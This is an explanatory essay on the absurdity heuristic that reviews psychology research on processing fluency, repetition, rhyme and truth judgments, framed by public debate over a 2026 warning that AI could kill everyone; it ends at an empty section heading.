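# The absurdity heuristic: do strange ideas seem false because they are hard to process?

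## What does it mean to reject an idea because it sounds absurd?

The absurdity heuristic is the rule of thumb that a claim is probably false if it violates what is typical. Someone who hears that a neighbour has seen a ghost, or that an amateur has built a perpetual-motion machine, usually applies the rule without noticing and dismisses the claim before weighing any reasons for it. Psychologists have asked since the 1970s why some statements feel truer than others. More recently, writers on rationality and forecasting have debated how much to trust the feeling that an idea is absurd.

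The claim that AI may soon kill everybody sounds absurd to many people. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe this could happen by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue), publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

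Two days after the posts, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". He does not think that machines are trying to take over or will be soon, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than people) that wanted humans gone would manage to kill all of them. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, did not call the danger absurd, but criticised Coxon for offering no documents, no examples of negligence and no project that anyone could shut down. Because Marcus called the claim absurd and also argued against it, it is hard to tell how much its strangeness influenced him.

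### The mirror image of representativeness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, tried to work out in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) what people are thinking when they object that something is absurd. He suggested that the absurdity heuristic, if it exists, mirrors the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut psychologists already knew well. He has since co-written a bestseller arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so he is not neutral about which absurd-sounding claims deserve a hearing.

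People who use the representativeness heuristic judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a type. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) illustrates this with Steve, whom a former neighbour describes as shy, tidy and passionate about detail. Asked whether Steve is a farmer, salesman, pilot, librarian or doctor, people favour librarian because he resembles their picture of one. In research with such problems, people ranked the occupations in exactly the same order by probability as by similarity.

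Yudkowsky described the reverse: the less an event resembles what a process normally produces, the less likely people think the process is to produce it. His examples, from 2007, were an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking. People can treat arguments in the same way. Marcus recalls that the New York Times Book Review dismissed Yudkowsky's own book as being like Scientology. If Marcus's summary is fair, the reviewer judged the book by what it resembled.

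We may not need a second heuristic to explain why people reject absurd ideas. Tversky and Kahneman's representativeness heuristic already includes a negative case: when A is unlike B, people think it improbable that A came from B. Yudkowsky found it easy to imagine a separate mental detector for absurdity, since human minds do not work with tidy probabilities, but he had no experiment to show that one exists. He offered some support for the idea by observing that some absurd claims seem to provoke people far more than others that are just as untypical.

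Suppose a man says that he saw a little blue man walking down the street yesterday. His listeners will disbelieve him, perhaps with some amusement. Now suppose he says that he is about to jump off a cliff and a little blue man will catch him, or that if a listener hands over their wallet, a little blue man will bring them a pot of gold. Yudkowsky suspects that people are more sensitive to absurdity in the cliff and wallet versions, because there it is a sign that a plan will fail or that someone is trying to cheat them.

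Part of that stronger reaction is reasonable. Wrongly believing the story about the street does the listener very little harm, whereas a wrong belief at the top of the cliff would be fatal. That danger is a good reason to demand more evidence before acting, but it doesn't make little blue men any less likely to exist. In the wallet case, the speaker profits from being believed and is therefore a less reliable witness, so the listener should consider the claim less likely as well as asking for more evidence before paying.

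Forecasts of new technology often come with a plan or a payment attached, and Yudkowsky thought that people were unusually fierce in calling them absurd. He quotes a 1913 accusation of fraud against the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who was selling shares in his Radio Telephone Company. The accusers called it absurd and deliberately misleading to say that the human voice would soon be transmitted across the Atlantic, but de Forest was right that it would be.

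People also looked for a trick behind Coxon's posts. Axios reports that some critics accuse AI companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. Forlini credits Coxon for giving up his Anthropic shares when he left. Whether he owns shares isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is, but a listener who suspects a trick has good reason to ask about them.

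### Why a heuristic is not yet a bias

A heuristic is a shortcut, and many shortcuts are good. Tversky and Kahneman compare the shortcuts people use to judge probability to the way people judge distance by clarity. Nearer objects usually look sharper, so the rule works most of the time, but it leads people to overestimate distances when visibility is poor.

Almost everything falls when someone lets go of it, so a person who rejects every report of an object falling upward will nearly always be right, but will be wrong about helium balloons. Yudkowsky uses this example to explain the absurdity heuristic, which rejects ideas that sound absurd. Absurdity bias is the error of applying the heuristic where better information should override it or where it does not work. Someone who can calculate how fast the balloon should rise ought to believe the calculation, however odd the result looks. Yudkowsky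 thinks the heuristic has an especially poor record at predicting the future, though some readers doubted this in the comments.

He was following up a short post by the economist Robin Hanson, *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?*, which ends with the open question of whether people overestimate or underestimate the probability of scenarios that are easy to imagine. The question is well framed, because calling a habit of judgement a bias means claiming that it errs in some direction, and somebody has to measure that direction to justify the claim.

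### A feeling, a poor fit and a verdict

People use "absurd" for at least three things. One is *felt absurdity*, the sense that a claim is ridiculous before one has considered any reasons. The idea that such feelings accompany thinking is old. *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, a paper on aesthetic judgement, recounts that the psychologist William James wrote of feelings of effort, familiarity, rightness or strangeness that are always present at the fringe of mental activity.

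"Absurd" can also mean that a claim seems, before any analysis, to match familiar patterns badly (low *surface plausibility*). Or it can mean that the speaker judges the claim extremely improbable.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noticed that the discussion had been conflating an idea's low surface plausibility with the verdict that it is absurd. Low surface plausibility is evidence against an idea, but it may change a careful person's estimate only a little. The verdict "Absurd!" means a probability below 1%, or below 0.1%, whereas "unlikely" might mean anything under 15%. The commenter accepted surface plausibility as some evidence, but held that it could never by itself justify calling a forecast about the distant future absurd.

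Another commenter put numbers on what the verdict can cost. Suppose that a forecaster calls ten claims absurd, meaning that each has a 1% chance, and that one of them comes true. The right figure was 10%. One way to score forecasters is to multiply together the probabilities that they gave to what actually happened:

- 1% each time: 0.99⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.009
- 10% each time: 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.039

The forecaster who called the ideas absurd was right nine times out of ten but still scored about four times worse, because the one miss lowered the relative score by a factor of ten and the nine hits together raised it by a factor of only about 2.4.

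People often feel that an idea is absurd without judging it false. *Judging Truth* (Brashier and Marsh, 2020), a review of how people decide what to believe, mentions some facts that feel false, such as that an octopus has three hearts and that the unicorn is Scotland's national animal. Anyone who looks these up should stop judging them false, even if they still feel false.

People sometimes call an ordinary idea absurd because a fact rules it out. In his post on Coxon, Marcus also calls it absurd to describe Coxon as an entry-level employee, given that Coxon had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) came much closer to relying on the feeling of absurdity alone when he admitted, in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, that absurdity was his main argument against Neom, a Saudi development whose plans included an extremely long skyscraper.

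### Ease, base rates, priors and likelihood ratios

*Processing fluency* is the experienced ease of perceiving, understanding or imagining something, and *disfluency* is its opposite. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* gives the example of students who find an exam easy and so expect a good mark, sometimes wrongly. Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, distinguish fluency by its source, separating perceptual fluency (clear print), retrieval fluency (a statement that comes readily to mind) and conceptual fluency (an idea whose parts the reader has just met elsewhere).

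A *base rate* is the share of a class that has some property. For a claim, the relevant base rate is the share of claims in its class that are true. In a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the base rate of engineers is 70%. A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. For the claim that a person drawn at random from that group is an engineer, a sensible prior is 0.7.

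A *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Tversky and Kahneman use the example of an urn of red and white balls, two-thirds of them one colour and one-third the other. Drawing a red ball is twice as probable if the urn is mostly red as if it is mostly white, and drawing a white ball is half as probable. Four reds and one white therefore have a likelihood ratio of 2⁴ × ½ = 8. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, so someone who started at even odds should now put the odds that the urn is mostly red at 8 to 1.

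When people judge by resemblance, they tend to ignore the base rate. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, participants read short personality sketches and gave the probability that each described an engineer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have differed between the two conditions by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, but participants gave essentially the same answers in both. With no sketch, they correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3, but when given a sketch written to be uninformative, they answered 0.5 in both conditions.

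If people reject strange claims because the claims resemble nothing they know, their disbelief will not necessarily match how often such claims turn out to be false.

### Two hypotheses about felt absurdity

One hypothesis is that felt absurdity is a *disfluency penalty*, a loss of belief that occurs only because a claim is hard to process. It builds on work by psychologists such as Schwarz (2023), who argues that people judge whether a claim is true by asking whether it fits what they already know, whether it is coherent, whether evidence supports it, whether others accept it and whether the source is credible. They can answer each question by examining the details or, with less effort, by noticing how easy the claim is to process. An unfamiliar idea could therefore seem to fail on all five questions before anyone has examined the details. If the hypothesis is right, making a strange claim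 easier to process should raise belief in it even though the evidence stays the same.

The rival hypothesis is that felt absurdity is a usable prior, because most claims that sound absurd are false and a person who starts out doubting them will do better than one who ignores how they sound. This requires the ratio of false to true claims to be higher among absurd-sounding claims than among the rest. That condition may be easy to meet, since Brashier and Marsh point out that most of what people hear in daily life is true. But meeting it justifies only some loss of belief. How much depends on the actual ratio, and a reflexive estimate of "below 1%" is justified only if false absurd-sounding claims vastly outnumber true ones. If this hypothesis is right, claims that struck people as more absurd should have come true less often.

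The disfluency hypothesis and the prior hypothesis can both be partly true, because the first is about where the feeling comes from and the second is about how well it tracks the truth. A feeling of effort can track the truth quite well. Brashier and Marsh give the capital of Argentina as an example. There are many false answers and only one true one, but people hear "Buenos Aires" more often than La Paz, Lima or Montevideo in its place, so the true statement comes to feel easier. Mikell and Powell add that if a statement feels familiar, somebody has probably said it before, and people are usually trying to say true things. Brashier and Marsh think that relying on ease makes people more accurate on the whole, but also exposes them to some illusions.

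The hypotheses have different implications for how to judge particular claims. A true statement printed in a faint typeface, or written in the jargon of an unfamiliar field, is hard to process for reasons unrelated to its truth, so it is a mistake to doubt it because of that difficulty. But a claim that contradicts a great deal of settled knowledge deserves a low prior even if it is easy to understand.

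The little blue man is a problem for the disfluency hypothesis if it has to explain all felt absurdity. Anyone can picture him, even at the foot of a cliff with his arms out, but nobody believes in him. Films have made killer machines easy to picture too, and a commenter under Hanson's post warned against trusting ease of imagination that comes from fiction. Such claims seem to feel absurd because they clash with what people already believe. Mikell and Powell observe that fluency researchers have no developed theory of how disfluency between concepts could lower judgements of truth unless people are also drawing inferences from their beliefs. So either these ideas are hard to process in some way that has little to do with picturing them, or a good part of felt absurdity has nothing to do with ease.

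## How does ease of processing become a judgment of truth?

Psychologists who think ease of processing makes statements feel true describe four steps. Something makes a statement easy to process, and the reader feels that ease, attributes it to the statement itself, and concludes that the statement is true. Most experiments vary the first step and measure the last, so researchers mostly have to infer the two in between.

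### From a source of ease to the verdict

Psychologists have studied repetition more than any other source of processing ease. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe a test in which a word slowly emerges from behind a pattern. People can read the word sooner if they have seen it before. Ease also extends to new things that resemble old ones. After studying strings of letters that followed hidden rules, people identified new strings faster if these followed the same rules. A new claim might therefore be easy to process because it is structured like many earlier claims. Reber and Unkelbach suspected that this ease would also make the claim seem truer, but there was little research on this in 2010.

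A statement is also easier to process when it is printed in strong contrast to its background, when it rhymes or is coherent, and when its earlier words make the last one predictable.

Repetition could raise belief without any feeling of ease, because people may remember hearing a statement and count that as confirmation. Begg and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in 1992. Their participants heard half of the statements from a man and half from a woman, and learned that everything one of them said was false. Anyone who later remembered who had made a statement should have rejected the false speaker's claims. But participants judged those claims true more often than statements they had never heard. They seem to have found the claims easier to process even when they had forgotten who made them.

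Repetition may make statements seem truer partly because of what people believe about repeated statements, not only because it makes them easier to process. In *Truth by Repetition … without repetition*, Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach found that merely telling people that a statement had been repeated made them judge it truer, though actually repeating it had a larger effect.

Mistakes can enter at the third step. Reber and Unkelbach think people cannot distinguish the ease that comes from past experience from the ease that comes from clear print. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) describe how a clearly printed statement might feel familiar, so that readers suppose they have met it before and take this as a sign that it is true. The paper cites a 1979 study by Bacon, whose participants gave higher truth ratings to statements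 they thought they recognised, whether or not they had seen them before.

### Clear print and rhyme

If ease itself raises belief, a statement that is easier to read should seem truer even to someone seeing it for the first time. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white screen, some in highly visible colors (blue or red) and others in moderately visible ones (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged the highly visible statements true more often than chance, and the moderately visible ones true at chance level.

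If we take the results literally, clear print made students somewhat more likely to believe a claim, while the paler colours made them neither more nor less likely to believe it. We shouldn't conclude much from this, because the paler statements were still legible and nobody knows what the students would have answered without any cue from the print. But the experiment supports the idea that ease makes claims seem true better than it supports the idea that difficulty makes them seem false.

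Rhyme has a similar effect. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) showed people unfamiliar aphorisms either in their original form ("Woes unite foes") or reworded so they no longer rhymed ("Woes unite enemies"). People judged the rhyming versions more accurate. The same researchers found this again in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), but the advantage shrank when they cautioned people to distinguish an aphorism's poetic form from its content. This fits the third step well, since people who notice where the ease comes from have less reason to attribute it to the claim.

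However, people in the first study rated the rhyming and non-rhyming versions equally comprehensible. If rhyme made the aphorisms easier to process, the difference did not show up in those ratings. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh suggested that people were judging truth partly by beauty. A later study, covered in PsyPost's *Expressions such as all for one one for all*, found that people also judged phrases with a mirrored structure to be more accurate than paraphrases without it. The effect is therefore not limited to rhyme, but these phrases are also more elegant than their paraphrases, so it is still unclear whether ease or beauty is responsible.

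The effect of clear print has not replicated well. Silva and colleagues collected effect sizes in standard deviations (*d*), and Reber and Schwarz's was only 0.13. Parks and Toth compared easy and difficult lettering in 2006 and found no reliable overall effect, only an interaction of 0.12. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke reported 0.51 in 2008. One of Unkelbach's experiments produced effects between 1.09 and 1.65, but he had just trained his participants to treat print as a clue to truth.

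Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies in which high contrast made statements easier to process, as shown by faster reading, but they found no effect of contrast on judged truth. After combining their data with the published studies, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought. Clear print alone probably does little to make a claim seem true.

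### Learning that easy means false

Ease of processing doesn't obviously indicate truth. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn to connect the two because they tend to go together in their experience. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) describe ease as a cue that people rely on because they usually can't observe directly whether a statement is true, but can observe how easily they process it. If the connection is learned, experience in which easily processed statements tend to be false should be able to reverse it.

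Unkelbach first showed that the usual effect appeared with print contrast. He then trained participants on easy statements, such as "A day has 24 hours" or "Aluminium is heavier than gold", giving them feedback on whether they had judged each one correctly. One group saw the true statements in strong contrast and the false ones in weak contrast, and the other group saw the reverse. Both groups then judged statements that hardly anyone knows to be true or false, such as the claim that cactuses can reproduce by parthenogenesis. The first group judged the easily read statements true more often, while the second group judged the hard-to-read ones true more often.

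In a third experiment, Unkelbach used the colour contrast of statements on a screen to teach participants that easy-to-read statements were false. When participants then judged a mix of repeated and new statements, they rated the new ones truer. What they had learned about contrast carried over to the ease that comes from repetition, as we should expect if both kinds of ease produce the same feeling.

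Silva and colleagues found limits to this. They tried to teach 25 students the reversed rule by making every repeated statement false and every new one true. The students did very well in training, but in the test they still called repeated statements true more often than new ones (62% against 54%). Another 20 students, who learned the reversed rule from print contrast, did apply it to print contrast.

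In a second experiment, Silva and colleagues used only print contrast in the training, then tested 47 students on statements that varied in both contrast and repetition. The table gives the approximate share of statements that the students called true, averaged over statements that were actually true and actually false.

| Statement in the test | Students who had learned that clear print means true | Students who had learned that clear print means false |
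|---|---|---|
| Repeated, clear print | 63% | 70% |
| Repeated, faint print | 56% | 78% |
| New, clear print | 54% | 55% |
| New, faint print | 49% | 60% |

The students in the right-hand column preferred faint print, so they had learned the lesson about contrast. But they also believed repeated statements more than new ones, by about 16 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the other group. Unkelbach's carry-over may therefore depend on a test in which only repetition varies, so that people have no chance to notice two kinds of ease. Silva and colleagues suspect that a short training session cannot override a lifetime's experience that repeated statements are usually true.

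People can also change what they take ease to mean without any training. Reber and Unkelbach give the example of a murder mystery, in which experienced readers know that the easy and obvious solution is wrong. Unkelbach and Stahl, in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, concluded that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people don't interpret this ease automatically.

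In *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020) reasoned that people might have learned to associate familiar claims on social media with fake news. They showed 49 people a set of statements, then asked whether each of these and some new ones had been used as fake news on social media. People said yes to 52% of the repeated statements and 42% of the new ones. In another sample of 152 people, the figures were 56% and 41%. The actual truth of the statements made no reliable difference.

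In a third experiment, 200 people answered a simpler question. Half said whether each statement was true, and the other half said whether it was false. Repetition raised the share of yes answers from 51% to 69% in the first group and lowered it from 48% to 40% in the second. These results count against two simpler explanations. If ease felt good and made people judge everything more kindly, repetition should not have led to more accusations of fake news. If ease strengthened whatever judgement people were making, repetition should have led to more "false" answers too.

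The fake-news result is weaker evidence than it appears, though. The question was whether a statement had been *used* as fake news, and someone who finds a statement familiar may reasonably infer that it has been circulating. Corneille and colleagues didn't ask the same people whether they believed the statements, so we can't tell whether those who said "fake news" also believed them less.

The experiments are good evidence that people learn what ease of processing means, though they seem to relearn it far more readily when ease depends on how easy the print is to read than when it comes from repetition. People should then be able to reinterpret difficulty too. Someone who has often seen strange results turn out to be correct might become less inclined than most people to doubt a claim because it is strange.

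### Ease compared with what?

How easy something feels may depend on how easy the reader expected it to be. In a memory experiment by Whittlesea and Williams (1998), which Reber and Unkelbach describe, people read real words, invented words that were easy to pronounce (HENSION) and invented words that were hard to pronounce (STOFWUS), then said which ones they had seen earlier. They read the real words fastest, but most often mistakenly "recognised" the pronounceable invented words. People expect to read real words easily. When an odd string of letters also turns out to be easy, they look for an explanation, and familiarity is a natural one.

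*Relative fluency* is the idea that a departure from the expected ease of processing affects judgement more than the ease itself does. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke applied it to truth in 2008 and found that high-contrast statements gained the most credibility when they followed a run of less legible ones. In 2009, they and Stahl found that people judged repeated statements truer when these were mixed with new ones, but not when every statement in the list was repeated.

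New statements may also seem less true when they appear alongside repeated ones. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier review that measured the effect of repetition in two ways. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones in the same session by 0.53 standard deviations, but truer than the same statements had been rated earlier by only 0.39. One explanation for the gap is that familiar statements reduce belief in the new ones around them, which would be close to a penalty for novelty.

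If this is right, an abruptly strange sentence in an otherwise ordinary article should seem less true than the same sentence in a book where every page is strange. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments varied print and repetition, not the strangeness of the claims. The evidence from print has also become doubtful. Aktepe and Heck tried to replicate the 2008 finding, varying how many statements appeared in one contrast before the contrast changed, and found that unexpected changes made no difference to judged truth. The evidence that relative fluency affects judgements of truth now comes mainly from experiments on repetition.

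### Ease of seeing and ease of understanding

Most absurd claims are legible, so if they are hard to process, the difficulty lies in their meaning. Experiments that vary the legibility of print may therefore be a poor guide to them. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) directly compared perceptual fluency (ease of seeing) with conceptual fluency (ease of understanding).

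Their 264 participants first read trivia statements. In the test they saw new statements and paraphrases of the old ones, in strong or weak contrast. The paraphrases kept the meaning of the old statements but changed how they looked. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" became "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". Half of the participants rated how true each statement was on a six-point scale, and the other half rated how pretty it was.

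Repeating the content raised the average truth rating from 4.09 to 4.52, while strong contrast raised it only from 4.26 to 4.36. Contrast changed prettiness ratings by a full point (3.44 against 4.44), and repetition didn't change them. In a second experiment, people learned which judgement to make only after the statement had disappeared, so they had to attend to both its meaning and its look. Repetition then raised truth ratings from 3.79 to 4.61, and contrast from 4.08 to 4.32.

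Vogel and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to the kind of ease that seems relevant to the question. They suggest that print may matter more when a reader has nothing better to judge by, which could explain why earlier studies that varied only the print sometimes found an effect. For a strange claim, the relevant ease or difficulty is probably conceptual.

### Judging truth by links in memory

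In 2017, Unkelbach and Rom proposed a different explanation for why repetition makes statements seem true. Under their *referential theory*, a statement activates references, which are whatever a person's memory contains about the things it mentions. The more references it activates, and the more coherently they are linked, the more likely the person is to judge it true. Hearing a statement once creates or strengthens links among its parts, so when the person hears it again, it matches something already in memory. A feeling of ease may accompany this process, but the theory doesn't depend on it.

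A claim with no links has nothing in memory to support it. Someone who has never heard of Osorno may know a lot about Chile but has nothing in memory that connects the two. The theory implies that clear print won't create this link, but hearing the claim once will create a weak one. Absurd claims often have a different problem. Anyone who hears about the little blue man knows plenty about men, streets and the colour blue, but those references don't fit together in the way the story requires. The theory can therefore explain why people disbelieve something they can easily picture.

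Ye and colleagues treat the two accounts as compatible, and many findings fit both. For example, Vogel's paraphrases preserved the links as well as the conceptual ease. A few results, however, distinguish between the two accounts.

Unkelbach and Rom found that after people had read "Othello was the last opera of Verdi", they responded faster to "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi" but were less inclined to believe it, even though it is true. If faster processing made statements seem true, belief should have risen. Referential theory attributes the drop to the first statement, which had just linked Verdi's last opera to the wrong title. According to Ye and colleagues, Udry and Barber similarly argue that repetition raises belief only if the repeated statements keep the same meaning.

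A 2015 experiment by Garcia-Marques and colleagues complicates this. They told people that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed. Shortly afterwards, these people were less likely than others to accept that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open, as in the Verdi example. A week later, they were *more* likely to accept it. They had apparently forgotten the detail but kept a general sense of having heard about sleeping crocodiles. That looks like an effect of fluency, although a defender of referential theory could reply that the links between crocodiles, sleep and eyes had outlasted the link to "closed".

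Other findings support the fluency explanation more clearly. "Foes" and "enemies" refer to the same people, so referential theory gives no obvious reason why a rhyme makes an aphorism more believable. Nor does it explain why training with coloured print can reverse which statements people believe. It also doesn't explain why repeated statements lose their advantage when the list contains no new ones, since the links in memory exist whatever else is on the list. But Silva's students kept trusting repeated statements after they had learned to distrust clear print, which suggests that repetition does more than produce a general feeling of ease.

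Vogel and colleagues tried to reconcile the fluency account with the Verdi result. They argued that response times mix the ease of seeing a statement with the ease of understanding it, so people may have responded faster to the Falstaff statement even though its meaning was harder to fit with what they had just read. This is a fair point about the measurement, but they define conceptual fluency broadly enough to include the ease of mapping a statement onto existing knowledge, and they acknowledge that this is the process Unkelbach and Rom describe. Under that definition, any claim that contradicts what someone knows is disfluent, so it would be misleading to say that the person rejected it only because it was hard to process. To show a disfluency penalty in the strict sense, an experimenter would have to make a strange claim easier to take in without making it fit any better with what the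 reader already believes.

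## Do strange claims seem false because they are hard to process or imagine?

Strange claims tend to feel hard to take in, and people tend to reject them. Readers may mistake the difficulty for a sign of falsehood, or they may find a claim difficult because they already think it is false. The claim may also clash with something they know, causing both the difficulty and the disbelief. All three explanations fit the observation, so it is not enough to show which one is right.

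### Does disbelief make a claim feel difficult?

Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues (2021) reversed the usual method in *Truth feels easy*. In five experiments with 712 people in total, they tested whether information that people know to be true feels easier to process than information they know to be false.

In the first experiment, participants judged true statements easier to read than false ones. The researchers repeated it in a large, preregistered study and found the same difference, but only for statements that participants knew to be true or false. In the other experiments, people found correct calculations easier to read and listen to than incorrect ones, and truth affected how easy a statement felt whether or not it was familiar.

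The digits in "4 + 3 = 8" are no harder to make out than those in "4 + 3 = 7". If the wrong sum feels harder to read, it must be because the reader knows it is wrong. So when someone says a claim is hard to grasp, the difficulty may be a result of their disbelief rather than its cause.

This weakens the disfluency hypothesis but doesn't refute it. When experimenters choose at random which statements to repeat, people's earlier beliefs cannot explain why they judge the repeated ones truer. Doubt and difficulty probably influence each other, so a slight doubt could make a claim feel harder to process, and that feeling could then strengthen the doubt.

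The results also matter for how far a person should trust the feeling. Unkelbach's learning account requires true information to have felt easier in people's past experience, and Nahon and colleagues found that it does feel easier once people know it is true. But people need a cue mainly when they don't know, and in that case ease of reading was no help. (Ease that comes from hearing the right answer more often than the wrong ones may still help.)

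If disbelief produces some of the difficulty, someone who treats the difficulty as further evidence counts the same doubt twice. Suppose they give a claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Their doubt makes the claim feel difficult, and they halve the odds because of that difficulty. They end up at 1 to 18, or about 5%, without learning anything new about the claim.

### Unfamiliar words

A new conclusion can be hard to take in because its words are unfamiliar, because the listener can't see how it could come about, or because it contradicts something the listener believes. Take the claim that a lake can suffocate people in a nearby village. A geologist might call this a limnic eruption, a term most people would not understand. In plain words, the claim is easy to understand but still baffling until someone explains that carbon dioxide can build up in deep water, escape all at once and flow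 downhill. It also contradicts the experience of anyone who has lived safely beside a lake.

Only the unfamiliar words and the missing explanation can make the claim seem false purely because it is hard to process. Whether a villager knows the term or the mechanism has no effect on how dangerous the gas is. But years of living safely beside lakes are limited evidence that lakes are safe.

If unfamiliar wording makes people doubt a claim, including some familiar words should make it seem more believable. McLennan (2023), in *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, tested this with trivia. For example, someone might first read that the Nile River flows northwards, and later judge the false claim that the Nile River is the longest river in Asia. Only the subject of the second claim is familiar from the first.

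In the first experiment, 292 people rated how interesting they found 40 claims, spent ten minutes on visual puzzles, and then judged another 40 claims true or false. They called repeated claims true 25 percentage points more often than new ones. They were no more likely to call a claim true when only half of it was repeated, and when that half was the end of the sentence instead of its subject, they called it true about 5 points less often than new claims.

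People might have rejected the half-repeated claims because they remembered the originals. McLennan therefore ran the experiment again with 208 people and a gap of almost three days. Repeated claims now had a 15-point advantage, and half-repeated claims still had none.

A third experiment, also with 208 people, tested whether ease of processing matters only by comparison. One group judged half-repeated claims alongside fully repeated ones, which should have made the half-repeated claims seem hard to process, and the other judged them alongside new claims, which should have made them seem easy. The two groups called almost exactly the same share of the half-repeated claims true.

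McLennan concluded that the results fit referential theory better than the fluency account, because reading about the Nile doesn't link it with Asia. The margins of error in the third experiment were about 6 points either way, so it could have missed a small benefit. A bigger limitation is that nearly everybody had already heard of the Nile, so one more mention is unlikely to have made the name much easier to process. The experiments therefore support the claim that familiar parts don't make an unfamiliar combination believable more strongly than the claim that jargon does no harm.

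### A missing explanation

People also struggle to explain some events. Foster and Keane, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, argue that surprise is a person's sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. Margaret Thatcher's death surprised few people, because she was old and in declining health. Michael Jackson's death surprised many, but would have surprised them less if they had known about his injuries and self-medication.

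In eight experiments, Foster and Keane found that the difficulty of explaining an outcome was the best predictor of how surprising people thought it. Partial explanations made outcomes less surprising. Asking people for several explanations instead of one, which took more work, made the same outcome more surprising.

That last result is about surprise at an event, which is different from disbelieving it, though it looks much like a pure penalty. A reader has to accept that a surprising outcome in a story happened, even if it is hard to explain, but someone who hears a surprising claim can avoid the work of explaining it by deciding that it is false. People probably do this often, though experiments on surprise can't establish that.

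Sometimes a listener can't explain something because there is no explanation to find. A commenter under *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* called arguing from a failure to imagine something "argument by failed search". How much the failure counts depends on who searched, how hard they looked and how likely they were to find an explanation if there was one. If a specialist in lakes spent a year looking for a way that a lake could suffocate a village and found none, that would be good evidence against the claim, while a tourist's failure after ten seconds of thought would be almost none.

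Marcus says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent machine would kill everybody. This is also a report of a failed search. It should carry some weight, since he has followed the subject closely, but it would carry more if we had reason to think people could work out such a machine's methods in advance.

Learning more can also make something seem stranger, so an idea can seem absurd because people understand it rather than because they have trouble understanding it. Foster and Keane repeat an example of two friends watching American football. A player punts on third down (kicks the ball away while his team still has another attempt left), and the friend who hardly knows the game is surprised only when the other explains what has happened. Similarly, someone who knows no physics may think a perpetual-motion machine is just a clever device, and find it absurd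 only after learning about energy.

### A clash with what people believe

Many true scientific claims contradict what people believed as children. In 2012 Shtulman and Valcarcel asked 150 college students to judge 200 short statements as quickly as they could. Science and everyday intuition agreed on some statements, such as "people turn food into energy", but disagreed on others, such as "air is composed of matter", because air seems like empty space. According to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*, the students took almost half a second longer on average to judge statements on which science and intuition disagreed.

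Old intuitions seem to survive alongside scientific knowledge and interfere with it. The students who got the most answers right were especially slow on the counterintuitive statements. If the delay came from having learned those facts less well, the best students should have been the fastest. In another study, biology professors took longer to classify plants as living than to classify moving but lifeless things.

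Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tried to remove the conflict. They gave 138 students a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter that explained common mistakes, and tested them on both subjects before and after. The matter tutorial, for instance, explained that vapours are material even though people can't see or feel them.

After students studied a subject, the gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements in that subject fell from 10 percentage points to 4. Across the whole experiment, students took about 120 milliseconds longer to answer counterintuitive statements correctly than intuitive ones. This delay shrank slightly with practice, but no more in the subject they had studied than in the other one.

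So the students came to accept more of the strange statements but didn't judge them any faster. If difficulty led directly to disbelief, the statements should have become easier to judge as disbelief fell. Current disbelief can't explain the delay either, because it appeared even when students answered correctly. The most likely cause is a conflict with an older intuition, which still slowed the students down even when they overruled it.

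Someone who took the delay as a sign of falsehood would have done badly on this test, because half of the counterintuitive statements were true and half were false but sound right, such as "rainbows occupy space". However, Shtulman and Young measured how fast people responded, not how easy the statements felt to process. A delay of about an eighth of a second may be too short for anyone to notice.

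### Is ease of imagination evidence?

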